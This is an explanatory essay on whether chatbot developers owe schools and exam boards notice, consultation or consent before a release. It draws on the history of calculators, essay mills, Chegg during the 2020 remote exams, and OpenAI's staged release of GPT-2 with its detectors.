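# The Sudden Arrival of Chatbots in Schools, and Whether AI Developers Owe Affected Institutions Notice and Consultation

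## Release decisions, schools and the question of notice

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language and is not built for any single use. The best known, ChatGPT, reached the public on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year, and schools and universities learned of it when their students did. It changed their work although they had neither bought it nor asked for it. A school, university or exam board in that position is an affected institution. People disagree about whether a company owes affected institutions a warning or a say before releasing such a chatbot.

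### Why a chatbot can do schoolwork

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that its developer trains to predict what comes next in text and then trains further to follow instructions. The enormous body of text used in training includes textbooks, essays and worked solutions. Most school assignments ask for a page or two on a subject that many people have already written about, which is close to the easiest request such a system gets. The developer doesn't have to add an essay feature, and couldn't easily remove the ability to write essays, because the same ability produces the letters, summaries and reports that other customers want. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, remarked that people were still discovering new uses, and misuses, for these systems, but homework was an obvious use. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026),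 the research organisation RAND found that 62 percent of American students from middle school to college used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48 percent in May.

### What a developer decides

One choice in releasing an AI model is who gets access. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, sorts the options into six levels, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one that anybody can download with all its parts. Staged release, near the closed end, means that the developer makes a model available in steps (smaller versions, selected users, limited features) so that problems show before everyone has it. The steps have no standard length, and Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A leak can also cut the stages short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion,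 only through its own servers, but somebody leaked the model itself within 12 days.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a system available from making it accessible, meaning usable in practice by people without special skills or equipment. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI offered its GPT-3 model through a connection meant for programmers, which few fourteen-year-olds would have used to avoid writing an essay. ChatGPT was a text box on a free website and required no programming, so the choice of interface was itself a release decision, and perhaps the decisive one for schools.

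The developer chooses the release date. A release in June gives most teachers in the northern hemisphere a summer to rewrite their assignments, while one in late November can come after teachers have assigned an essay but before it is due. The developer also chooses whether each feature is on or off by default, and an overworked administrator may never open the settings page, which leaves the developer's choice in place for the school.

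Lastly, the developer chooses which tools to supply with the system. An AI-text detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written, matters a great deal to an accused student. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer puts into the model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. Developers face all these choices again with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, for example by operating a web browser, and may therefore complete an online assignment as well as draft the answers.

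Developers make most release decisions, as Solaiman observes, although judging the wider effects takes expertise "rarely housed in one organization". Under OpenAI's current procedure, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The company seeks outside feedback on risk from academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A school would be consulted only if someone thought to ask it.

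OpenAI's general answer to the worry about unprepared institutions is a policy it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems to the public early and often so that society and the company both learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves in steps, each system is practice for the next, and holding systems back would deprive everyone of that practice. One stated aim is to "give society time to adapt", and the document lists societal disruption among the ways AI could go wrong. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. His objection is especially relevant to education, where the danger is seldom immediate and the evidence comes slowly. The time to adapt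 also comes after release, when the public is already using the system, so its value to a school depends on how fast the school can respond.

### Work that nobody watches

Schools and universities base many of their judgements of students on unsupervised work such as homework, essays and take-home tests. This is reasonable, since a long essay or a programming project does not fit into an hour in an exam hall, and supervision takes money and staff. *The Variety of Assessment Methods in Higher Education* (2024) reports that coursework and practical work in British degrees make up on average 29 percent of the final result in physics, 53 percent in mechanical engineering and 59 percent in computer science. The unsupervised share is lower, because staff supervise some of the practical work in laboratories. However, many exams are now taken outside the exam hall. Times Higher Education's *Ban all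 remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* describes freedom-of-information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024, which showed that 78 percent relied on remote online exams for marks that count and only 10 percent of institutions invigilated all such exams online.

An integrity shock occurs when a new technology or service abruptly makes unsupervised work weaker evidence of a student's skill. An essay written at home is evidence of skill only while students without the skill have trouble getting a competent one. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 70 can write a competent essay alone and do so, and three of the other 30 get one from a friend or a website. A teacher holding a competent essay can then be 96 percent sure (70 out of 73) that the student has the skill. If 20 of the 30 use a chatbot instead, the figure drops to 78 percent (70 out of 90). If all 30 use one,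 a competent essay no longer helps the teacher tell who has the skill. The 70 honest students' essays also lose value as evidence, even though those students work as they did before.

Schools can respond by changing rules, courses or exams, but none of these has changed quickly, even rules, which should be the easiest. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports a survey of 1,254 American school principals, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, three years after ChatGPT's release. Of those principals, 58 percent had no written policy on generative AI.

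Courses take longer to change. Every Australian higher education provider submitted an action plan on AI in July 2024, but more than a year later Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) still called the need for reform urgent. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, written for the country's university regulator, they judge it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. Universities can then only allow AI within limits, set tasks where its use does not matter, or supervise students. They consider limits weak because allowing any AI use usually amounts in practice to allowing it for the whole task. Redesigning a whole degree around a few well-secured assessments seems to them the most complete response, but it needs money up front, a lot of coordination, and academics willing to give up some control over their own subjects.

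Exams are the slowest to change. On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, the English government opened a consultation on a new national curriculum, including new content for GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. According to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), the final curriculum should appear in summer 2027, with first teaching from September 2028. Ofqual (2026), the exam regulator, expects teaching of the first reformed GCSEs to start in September 2029. Since a GCSE course usually lasts two years, the first pupils would sit the new exams in 2031. Chatbots are only one of the reform's many concerns, so the timetable is evidence of how long exam reform usually takes, not of how long a response to AI must take.

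In the meantime, the regulator, Ofqual, is relying on warnings. It sent its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) to the exam boards on 18 November. The same day, the teachers' magazine Tes (2026) reported a warning from Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, that students who hide AI help with coursework could lose an entire qualification. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that plans for written coursework will also face "far more scrutiny" under the reformed qualifications.

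### Adoption and arrival

Slow change would cause less trouble if schools controlled which technology entered their classrooms, as they have for most of it. Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Boryga in *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, "A middle schooler has never dragged a smart board into a classroom." In the education magazine *Kappan*, Reich and Dukes (2025) call the usual process adoption. A committee compares products, a few classes try one out, the district buys it, and teachers get training and later support. They acknowledge that few real purchases fully match this description, but most go through something like it.

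Students, teachers or vendors bring an arrival technology into a school that has no plan or training for it. Reich and his co-author, the journalist Jesse Dukes, interviewed 35 American teachers between November 2023 and May 2024. One, a social studies teacher in Oregon whom they call Ms. O'Neil, came back from two years' leave and wondered why all her students had switched to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing gave them free use of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, but nobody had warned her, not even a colleague.

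Older technologies had some of these features. Pocket calculators, mobile phones and Wikipedia also reached schools uninvited, but slowly enough for schools to work out a response. Reich and Dukes give two reasons why ChatGPT was different. Nearly every American secondary student already had a phone with internet access outside the school's control, usually with a school laptop as well, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, against nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Reich's view carries some weight because his research, as MIT News describes it, centres on the idea that technology changes education only gradually.

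The American survey fits this account. Campos and Singleton asked principals whether their teachers were using generative AI in June of each year. The share who said yes rose from 6 percent in 2022 to 90 percent in 2025, but by then only 64 percent of schools had given staff any training on it. The principals were recalling events up to three and a half years earlier, so the early figures are less reliable than the late ones. Still, it is clear enough that use came before training. Support was also weaker in schools with more disadvantaged students.

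Reich and Dukes note that AI also enters schools when vendors add it to software the schools chose years ago, a route that has become more important since they wrote. In these cases the school followed a proper purchasing process, but for a product that did not yet have the AI features.

Schools can remove a technology after it arrives, as those that once allowed phones and now lock them in pouches have done. Reich and Dukes think educators should remove chatbots too if they harm learning more than they help it. But the harms of phones took years to become clear, and schools that then restricted them had to undo habits that had already formed.

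### Notice, consultation and consent

People who complain that nobody asked the schools may be making any of three demands, some of which would burden a developer much more than others.

Notice means telling those affected before a release, without asking for their view. A developer that writes to exam boards in September about a product due in November has given notice, even if every board objects and the product comes out on schedule.

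Consultation means asking those affected before a release, when their answers can still change it. England's curriculum consultation has the usual parts: a published draft, questions, about ten weeks to reply, and a promised summary of the responses. The government still makes the final decision. A chatbot developer would have to discuss the release date, features or default settings with those affected while it was still willing to change them.

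Consent means letting those affected refuse. A school might refuse a product for itself, or schools together might stop its release. An individual school's refusal works well for software that runs on school accounts, but it achieves much less against a public website, because blocking the site on the school's network doesn't stop students from using it on their phones or at home. Solaiman writes that the people most affected by AI systems "must be empowered to shape" them or to opt out entirely, which is close to asking for both consultation and consent.

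All three get harder when the effects are diffuse, meaning that a harm or burden is spread over very many people and places and is small or hard to trace in each. One example is a teacher spending her Sunday rewriting an assignment because of a release. A concentrated effect, such as that of an attack on a hospital's computers, falls heavily on a few people or places, and investigators can usually trace it.

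Formal risk reviews at AI companies look mainly for concentrated harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and closely tracks only harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high and addresses lesser harms through its other safety work.

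Lost value in homework fits none of the four categories, even where the total cost is large. If each of the roughly 130,000 schools in the United States spent $10,000 of staff time coping with a release, the total would be $1.3 billion. That is above the $1 billion threshold, but the cost would not come from a single incident.

### Five questions to ask of a release

The history of a particular release shows which of the demands, if any, the developer met. Five questions draw it out.

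1. **How did the developer stage the release?** Smaller versions, selected users and limited features all count as stages. A "preview" that anyone can open on the first day does not.
2. **Who outside the company heard first?** Journalists, business partners and security researchers often get early word. What matters here is whether anyone responsible for teaching or examining did.
3. **How long before the public did they hear?** A week lets a school draft a message to parents. Changing a course takes at least a term, and changing a national exam takes years.
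4. **What tool did institutions receive to cope?** It might be a detector, a watermark, an administrator's control or a teaching guide, and it has to work well enough to rely on.
5. **Could they refuse?** A switch that a school can find only after the feature is live gives it less of a choice than a feature that stays off until the school turns it on.

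## Calculators, essay websites and homework-answer services before 2022

American schools took about twenty years to settle what to do about pocket calculators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared ChatGPT with the calculator, and many people find the comparison reassuring because calculators also alarmed parents and teachers, and mathematics teaching survived. Two more recent threats to academic integrity are less reassuring precedents. Essay websites sold papers for more than two decades before Australia and England outlawed the trade, and in 2020 the homework company Chegg was answering questions from exams that students were still taking.

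### Calculators

Pocket calculator prices fell sharply in 1974 and 1975, and soon a basic model cost less than $10, according to *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976), a notice in a journal for Alberta's mathematics teachers. The makers sold calculators to the general public, and little except price slowed their spread among students.

In September 1974 the board of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), an American teachers' association, called the calculator a "valuable instructional aid". A year later it approved a list of nine classroom uses, including checking answers and tackling problems too long to do by hand. In April 1980 the NCTM recommended that all students have calculators throughout their school mathematics, while accepting that young children need a good deal of work on numbers without them.

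Classrooms adopted calculators much more slowly. Marilyn Suydam, an education professor at Ohio State University, collected the surveys of the period in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981). By then 75 percent of American 9-year-olds and 85 percent of 17-year-olds had a calculator or could use somebody else's. Of 194 Missouri teachers interviewed in 1979, 84 percent thought children should have calculators in school, but only 35 percent had used them in a mathematics class, and 80 percent wanted children to master the four basic operations first. In another 1979 survey, 37 percent of parents and school board members accepted calculators for homework and 22 percent for tests, compared with 66 and 50 percent of educators. Around 1987 Suydam told the Los Angeles Times, in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that roughly 20 to 50 percent of elementary classes made some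 use of calculators. She blamed the low figure on resistance from parents and teachers.

The doubters had a reasonable worry. John Saxon, who published back-to-basics mathematics textbooks, argued that children who got calculators too early would treat them as "a magic box" and never acquire the number sense they needed to use them well. Many researchers tested this. Ray Hembree's doctoral thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), pooled 79 research reports containing 529 measured effects on achievement and attitude. When calculators accompanied traditional teaching, the average student's paper-and-pencil skills improved in every grade except the fourth (ages nine and ten), where sustained use appeared to damage them. Hembree and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the analysis in a journal in 1986. A later NCTM research brief, *Calculator Use*, reviewed nearly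 200 studies and found no harm to skills. NCTM was not neutral, having recommended calculators since 1974, but the two reviews mostly agree.

This research appeared roughly a decade after calculator prices collapsed, and it mainly concerns calculators that teachers chose to use in lessons. It is weak evidence about students who secretly use a machine at home to avoid the work, which is the main worry about chatbots.

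Exams changed last, though with plenty of notice. Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test*, reported that the College Board had announced on 31 October 1990 that students could use calculators on the SAT, the American college admissions test, from spring 1994. Its trustees had put off the decision in September, partly over questions about calculators. The oldest students due to sit the new test had only just started ninth grade, so their teachers had most of high school to prepare them. The change took effect in 1994 (Pew Research Center, 2026), almost twenty years after calculators fell below $10. The notice came from the College Board, which controlled the exam's timetable and could keep calculators out until it was ready.

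Graphing calculators, which draw the graph of an equation on a small screen, reached schools by a different route. Casio was selling one by the mid-1980s. Franklin Demana and Bert Waits, mathematics professors at Ohio State who ran technology workshops for teachers, saw that such a machine would let teachers use their methods without a computer lab, and in the late 1980s they invited the manufacturers to a workshop. According to West (1991), in *Graphing Calculator Lending New Insight Into Intricacies of Math, Advocates Say*, only Texas Instruments came, although Casio, Hewlett-Packard and Sharp were all selling graphing calculators by then. Its engineers watched teachers work through problems and asked them how to improve the existing machines. This work led to the TI-81, which the company released in 1990. Foley (2024), a mathematics educator who worked with both professors, traces its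 design to software that Waits had developed.

This was consultation in the full sense, because the teachers' answers changed the product before it went on sale. The company continued to consult teachers. According to its own account, *Learning From Teachers Beyond the Classroom* (THE Journal, 2001), it used ten or more advisers on a project, lent teachers machines to try, and gave textbook authors advance information about new products. It designed the TI-83, released in 1996, with the committee that was developing a new Advanced Placement exam in statistics, a college-credit exam for high-school students. A training programme that grew out of Demana and Waits's project taught more than 70,000 teachers in about a decade. Teachers also asked the company to promise that a model would stay basically unchanged for at least five years, an unusual request in consumer electronics.

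School districts could also decline to buy the TI-81, though Pittsburgh's budgeted for 1,000 of them.

Texas Instruments had good commercial reasons for this. A teacher who recommended a model could lead a whole class to buy it, and Education Week (2007) attributed the company's dominance of the school market partly to its teacher training and to the lessons for its machines in major textbooks. The professors had issued the invitation, and three companies that already had a product to sell stayed away. The teachers at the workshop were probably keener on technology than most, since they had chosen to attend. Texas Instruments later conceded that less sophisticated users were harder to listen to, although their criticisms could matter more.

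People tend to merge two precedents from the history of calculators. The cheap pocket calculator was what Reich and Dukes call an arrival technology, and schools took most of two decades to absorb it. Schools adopted the graphing calculator, by contrast, after its maker had spent years talking to teachers. ChatGPT reached schools the way the pocket calculator did, but much faster, and no exam board could keep it out of homework.

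The pocket calculator is also a poor model for the chatbot because it does only part of a mathematics problem. The Los Angeles Times described a fourth-grade class in Santa Ana, California, in which groups of four used calculators to order a restaurant meal for no more than $25, including tax and tip. The children still had to decide what to add. Other teachers could also shift their lessons from arithmetic to problem solving, because calculators could not do the problem solving. A chatbot given a photograph of the menu can do the whole exercise and explain its working, so a teacher who shifts the lesson to a more advanced skill may find that the chatbot can do that too.

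Calculators also mattered mainly to one subject, whose teachers had a national association with settled views. A chatbot developer would have to hear from teachers of English, history, languages and programming, and from exam boards in many countries. This makes consultation harder, but it's easy to exaggerate the difficulty, since Texas Instruments learned a great deal from only ten or so advisers. The difference in incentives seems more important to me. Texas Instruments needed teachers to recommend its calculators, whereas a free chatbot can reach students without a teacher's help.

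### Essay websites and ghostwriters

The trade in essays is older than the web. On 19 October 1972 Boston University, acting for seven colleges in the area, sued a group of term-paper companies. A week later a judge ordered six of them to stop selling papers (The Harvard Crimson, *Paper firms are reeling and rocking*, 1972). The following year Massachusetts made it a crime to sell a paper if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that a student would hand it in as original work. The maximum penalty was a $100 fine and six months in prison.

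The web undid much of this, because a company anywhere could now find customers in Boston. Barrie and Presti (2000), in *Digital plagiarism*, reported almost 1.6 million visits to one site, School Sucks, which opened in the summer of 1996. The question of whether such sites gave schools notice or staged their launch hardly applies, since their customers needed teachers not to know. Many sites did carry a disclaimer that their papers were for research only.

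In 1997 a member of Boston University's legal office posed as a student and told several term-paper companies that she would submit their work as her own. Despite their disclaimers, each company supplied a finished paper, and many of the papers came with a title page already made out for the course. In October the university sued eight companies in federal court, accusing them of fraud and racketeering (BU Bridge, *BU sues Internet term-paper mills*, 1997).

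Judge Patti Saris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts dismissed the university's case, *Trustees of Boston Univ. v. ASM Communications*, on 4 December 1998. The racketeering claim failed on a technical point about how the university had described the companies. The university could not use the state's term-paper law because only the state could enforce it. In 1973 legislators had considered a bill to let university trustees go to court themselves, but they passed one without that power. Twenty-five years later, the state declined to prosecute.

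For the remaining claims, at least $75,000 had to be at stake for each company. The university could prove that one student had bought a paper from one of the companies and handed it in for credit, and it had evidence of perhaps two dozen other sales. Saris thought any attempt to put a figure on the lost value of a Boston University degree "would be speculative". The university had 25,000 students whose degrees might each have lost a little value, but the court needed a sum for each defendant. A university that sued a chatbot developer over the lost value of its homework would probably have the same difficulty. Boston University planned to try again in a state court, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court rejects term paper ad claim* (1998).

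In 1994 John Barrie, a graduate student and teaching assistant at Berkeley, built a website where neurobiology students could review one another's term papers. He came to believe that 15 to 30 percent of the 123 students had plagiarised in some form, and he found that some were taking papers from the site and submitting them in other classes. Vie describes in *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com* how Barrie's company launched a checking service called Plagiarism.org in April 1999 and its successor, Turnitin, in January 2000. Plagiarism.org charged $20 to check up to thirty papers.

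To match text, the company reduces each new paper to a digital "fingerprint" and calculates how much of it overlaps with anything in its archive of papers from the web and from earlier classes. Each submitted paper then joins the archive, so the service improves as more schools use it. Vie objects that Barrie responded to a problem caused by one technology by selling another, when he could have tried to build a culture of honesty in his class. Vie may be right, but the service at least let a teacher with 300 students check all their papers.

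Turnitin arrived about three and a half years after School Sucks. Schools paid for it without any contribution from the essay sites. It worked well against websites that sold the same paper many times, but much less well against ghostwriters, whose new essays have no original for the software to find. Chatbot essays pose the same problem, so Turnitin's later AI detector has to work on a different principle.

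Researchers call it contract cheating when a student gets a third party to do assessed work, and governments eventually acted against the sellers. Australia published a draft law for comment in early 2019. IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services* explains that a loose definition might have caught professional editors who legitimately correct students' prose. Parliament passed the *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020) on 26 August 2020, and it became law on 3 September. According to the regulator, TEQSA, anyone who provides or advertises such a service to students in Australian higher education, whether from inside the country or abroad, risks a large fine and up to two years in prison. The PIE News' *Australia cracks down on contract cheating* (2022) reported that TEQSA moved to ban the top 40 cheating websites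 in August 2022.

The UK Parliament outlawed essay mills in England in April 2022 through the Skills and Post-16 Education Act. The Australian law came 24 years after School Sucks launched, and the English one almost 26. ChatGPT came out seven months after the English law passed and offered students free essays on demand.

The laws against essay mills would be hard to apply to chatbot developers. Legislators aimed them at businesses that exist to help students cheat, and even then the Australian drafters had to take care over how the law treated editors. A chatbot developer has reason to know that some students will hand in what its product writes, but it usually cannot tell whether an essay is for a teacher or a newsletter. The only consultation in this episode was about the law, when the government asked affected people such as editors for their views. Nobody had consulted schools about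 the essay mills themselves.

### Chegg and the exams of 2020

Chegg, an American company, began with services such as textbook rental but became known among academics for its "homework help". Subscribers could post up to 20 questions a month, and a Chegg-approved expert or another user would post a worked solution that all subscribers could read. The company aimed to answer within two hours, but answers often came within 15 minutes, according to Times Higher Education's *Chegg*. That is fast enough to be useful during an unsupervised exam.

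In spring 2020, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, universities moved their exams into students' homes, unsupervised, with very little time to think it through. Chegg had released nothing new, but its service, which had mostly threatened homework, now threatened exams as well.

In *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021) counted by hand the questions that users posted on Chegg each day from September 2018 to August 2020 in computer science, physics, chemistry, and mechanical and electrical engineering.

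| Period | Questions per day, 2018–19 | Questions per day, 2019–20 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to March | 9,510 | 10,666 | 12% |
| April to August | 6,759 | 20,025 | 196% |

Chegg was growing slowly in the months before the switch. Its traffic normally fell after March, by 29 percent in 2019, but in 2020 it rose by 88 percent.

It is less clear how much of the increase was cheating. Times Higher Education described the 196 percent as a rise in exam-style questions, but the researchers had counted every question, including ordinary homework. Their evidence about exams comes from examples. Some questions still showed the marks available, some contained numbers that an exam system seemed to have randomised for each student, and some users posted long runs of short questions. Students stuck at home had fewer tutors and classmates to ask, so honest use probably grew too. In chemistry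 the increase was 172 percent in April but 326 percent in August, when most universities have few exams, although summer courses may explain part of the August rise. Lancaster himself wrote in BioMed Central's *Has the pandemic driven more students to cheat?* (2021) that nobody could say for sure that cheating had increased, only that the potential for it had.

Chegg was in a good position to warn universities. The questions were arriving on its own servers, and its chief executive said in June 2020 that the company had noticed its growth from 15 March. It also had a reason to keep quiet, as its share price rose from $34 at the start of April to $86 at the start of August. Its honour code forbade cheating, but Lancaster and Cotarlan found no sign that anyone approved questions before they went live, or that the company delayed them.

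Universities could demand the removal of questions that infringed their copyright. Berkeley made scores of such requests, and Chegg usually complied within a few hours. An academic quoted in Physics Today's *College instructors adapt their teaching to prevent cheating* said this was "not quick enough to prevent cheating on an exam".

On 13 January 2021, ten months after the switch to remote teaching, Chegg launched Honor Shield, a free tool that lets instructors block exam questions in advance. *Is the Chegg Honor Shield tool an effective promotor of academic honesty*, a question on a website for academics, describes the procedure. An instructor registers and, once Chegg has verified the account, uploads the exam and sets a blocking period, which Chegg says can last from 4 to 24 hours. During that period Chegg blocks questions and answers that match the exam, and it deletes the uploaded material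 a month later.

Honor Shield gave instructors something close to a right of refusal, which neither pocket calculators nor essay sites had offered, but instructors had to request it separately for each exam. Instructors who had never heard of Chegg got no protection, because Chegg answered questions by default. Those who used Honor Shield had to give an unused exam to a company that made its money from students who wanted answers, and Chegg's competitors could still answer the questions. By October 2022 Chegg (2022) was listing measures that required less work from instructors, including software that looked for the keywords of obvious exam questions and staff who reviewed what it found.

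Chegg could block exam questions fairly easily because every question passed through one company and waited for an expert. A chatbot answers in seconds, students can reword a blocked question, and if one developer blocks it, other chatbots can still answer it. An arrangement like Honor Shield would therefore need the main developers to act together, and would still not cover models that students run on their own computers.

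Universities could have closed the gap by returning every exam to a supervised hall, but some instructors preferred to keep the option of remote exams after campuses reopened. Jonathan Perry, who taught physics at the University of Texas at Austin, told Physics Today that about a quarter of his students had taken their finals from home the previous spring. Many exams were therefore still unsupervised when ChatGPT appeared.

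## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in stages

Three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI considered GPT-2, a much weaker text generator, too risky to release all at once. It published the model in four steps over nine months, and studied possible misuse during that time. This was the first staged release of a language model.

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could write a page or more of coherent prose. It produced reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, but did much worse on technical ones. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

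OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, explained that the company was holding back the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. The company listed writing assistants among the benefits and did not mention schoolwork. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but expected the delay to give them time to discuss what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

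### Four sizes in nine months

The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The larger ones generally wrote more coherently.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects and a model legal agreement |
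| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

OpenAI used the time between releases to monitor online forums for signs of misuse and to consult outside researchers. In August it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest version, but neither did.

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), describes four research partners at universities or academic institutes that had early access to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. For each model size, they showed 200 people a story that GPT-2 had continued from the first sentence of a New York Times article. On average, readers rated the credibility of stories from the three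 larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Some readers spotted contradictions or suspected fake news, but none suggested in their written comments that the story had no human author. OpenAI treated the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest model.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, and found that it soon picked up each group's vocabulary and themes. Researchers at the University of Oregon wrote prompts to expose bias. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after further training on a specialised subject.

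These partnerships required long negotiations. A partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. A research university can assign lawyers to negotiate terms like these, but a school would struggle to do so.

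### The detector

OpenAI's simple detector from May used the words and pairs of words in a text to predict whether GPT-2 had written it. When GPT-2's word choice was unrestricted, the detector was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

For the November release, OpenAI trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's writing from ordinary web text. In tests on passages of roughly 350 words, half of them written by the full GPT-2 model, this classifier was about 95 percent accurate. Its accuracy passed 90 percent when passages reached about 70 words.

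OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough for a detector to be used alone. It wanted people to combine the detector's results with human judgement, public education and metadata about how a text was produced, such as how long it took to write. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. For example, if a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 45 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Almost a third of the accused students would be innocent.

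People who want to avoid detection can make it harder. When OpenAI used the original GPT-2 as a detector, judging each text by the probability the model assigned to it, the method was right 83 to 85 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 percent when researchers gave the model that wrote the texts further training on Amazon reviews. The 95 percent accuracy of OpenAI's stronger detector applies to one model from 2019. Publishing that detector helped researchers, but it also let cheats check their text against it. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, and in 2023 it had to build a new detector for its later models.

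People could get better at recognising machine text with practice. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers did little better than chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. An hour of similar practice might have helped teachers, had it been offered.

### Was the caution needed?

The February announcement annoyed many people in AI research, and some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses this accusation. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, thought more highly of the model than the accusers did. The author, who in late 2016 had searched an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence, was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

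Other objections concerned how OpenAI had made its decision. EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) presented the case for publishing without reaching a verdict, and argued that judging misuse takes people from several fields who know their history. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never depended more on social media for the truth.

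The critics were right that OpenAI could not hold the technology back for long. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. One student in Munich built a copy and decided not to publish it, while a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger models, so the last stage can't have protected anybody much. OpenAI says it kept to its timetable mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

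OpenAI found some discussion of misuse on public forums but little sign that anyone was acting on it. The company thought press attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, the warning about misuse attracted some potential misusers. The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. The danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have helped, and misuse by skilled groups such as state agencies would have been hard to detect.

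The staged release did bring OpenAI publicity. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported that the full model was now out. But nine months of legal agreements, surveys and detector research would be a laborious way to get headlines, and the uncertainty that OpenAI admitted in February seems to have been genuine. In 2023, Solaiman noted that some people still recommended staged release.

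### Whom the stages protected

OpenAI designed the stages to protect people who might read fake news, receive spam or suffer abuse online. It also wanted to give the public time to learn to trust written text a little less. Besides the partners, it spoke to AI researchers, companies that disinformation might target, activists against online abuse, and Congress. Solaiman and colleagues name no school, exam board or teaching body among those they consulted. They mention the education system once in their discussion, in a parenthesis, as a place that might need to track metadata to detect machine-written text.

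Universities therefore took part as research institutions, and nobody asked them about their own essays and exams. In its May update, OpenAI did invite "organizations potentially affected by large language models" to contact it through an online form. A school could have filled in the form, but only if it already followed AI research closely enough to know it was affected.

The omission did little harm at the time. GPT-2 drifted off topic and usually needed several attempts, so a student who relied on it would probably have got a bad mark. But the process left an important gap. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that OpenAI would have to alert those affected if misuse appeared, and they called the right way of doing so "an open question". The warning they had in mind would come after misuse had begun, which is too late to count as notice of a release.

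*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy: a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who received early access, so that a wider range of people could test a model without fear of losing access for reporting something unflattering. OpenAI had picked its own partners, who studied the dangers it already had in mind, whereas an independent board might have included a teacher.

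### GPT-3 and the rules on student work

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers send requests to it. Quizlet, which makes study tools for students, was among the first customers and had access well before most schools had heard of GPT-3.

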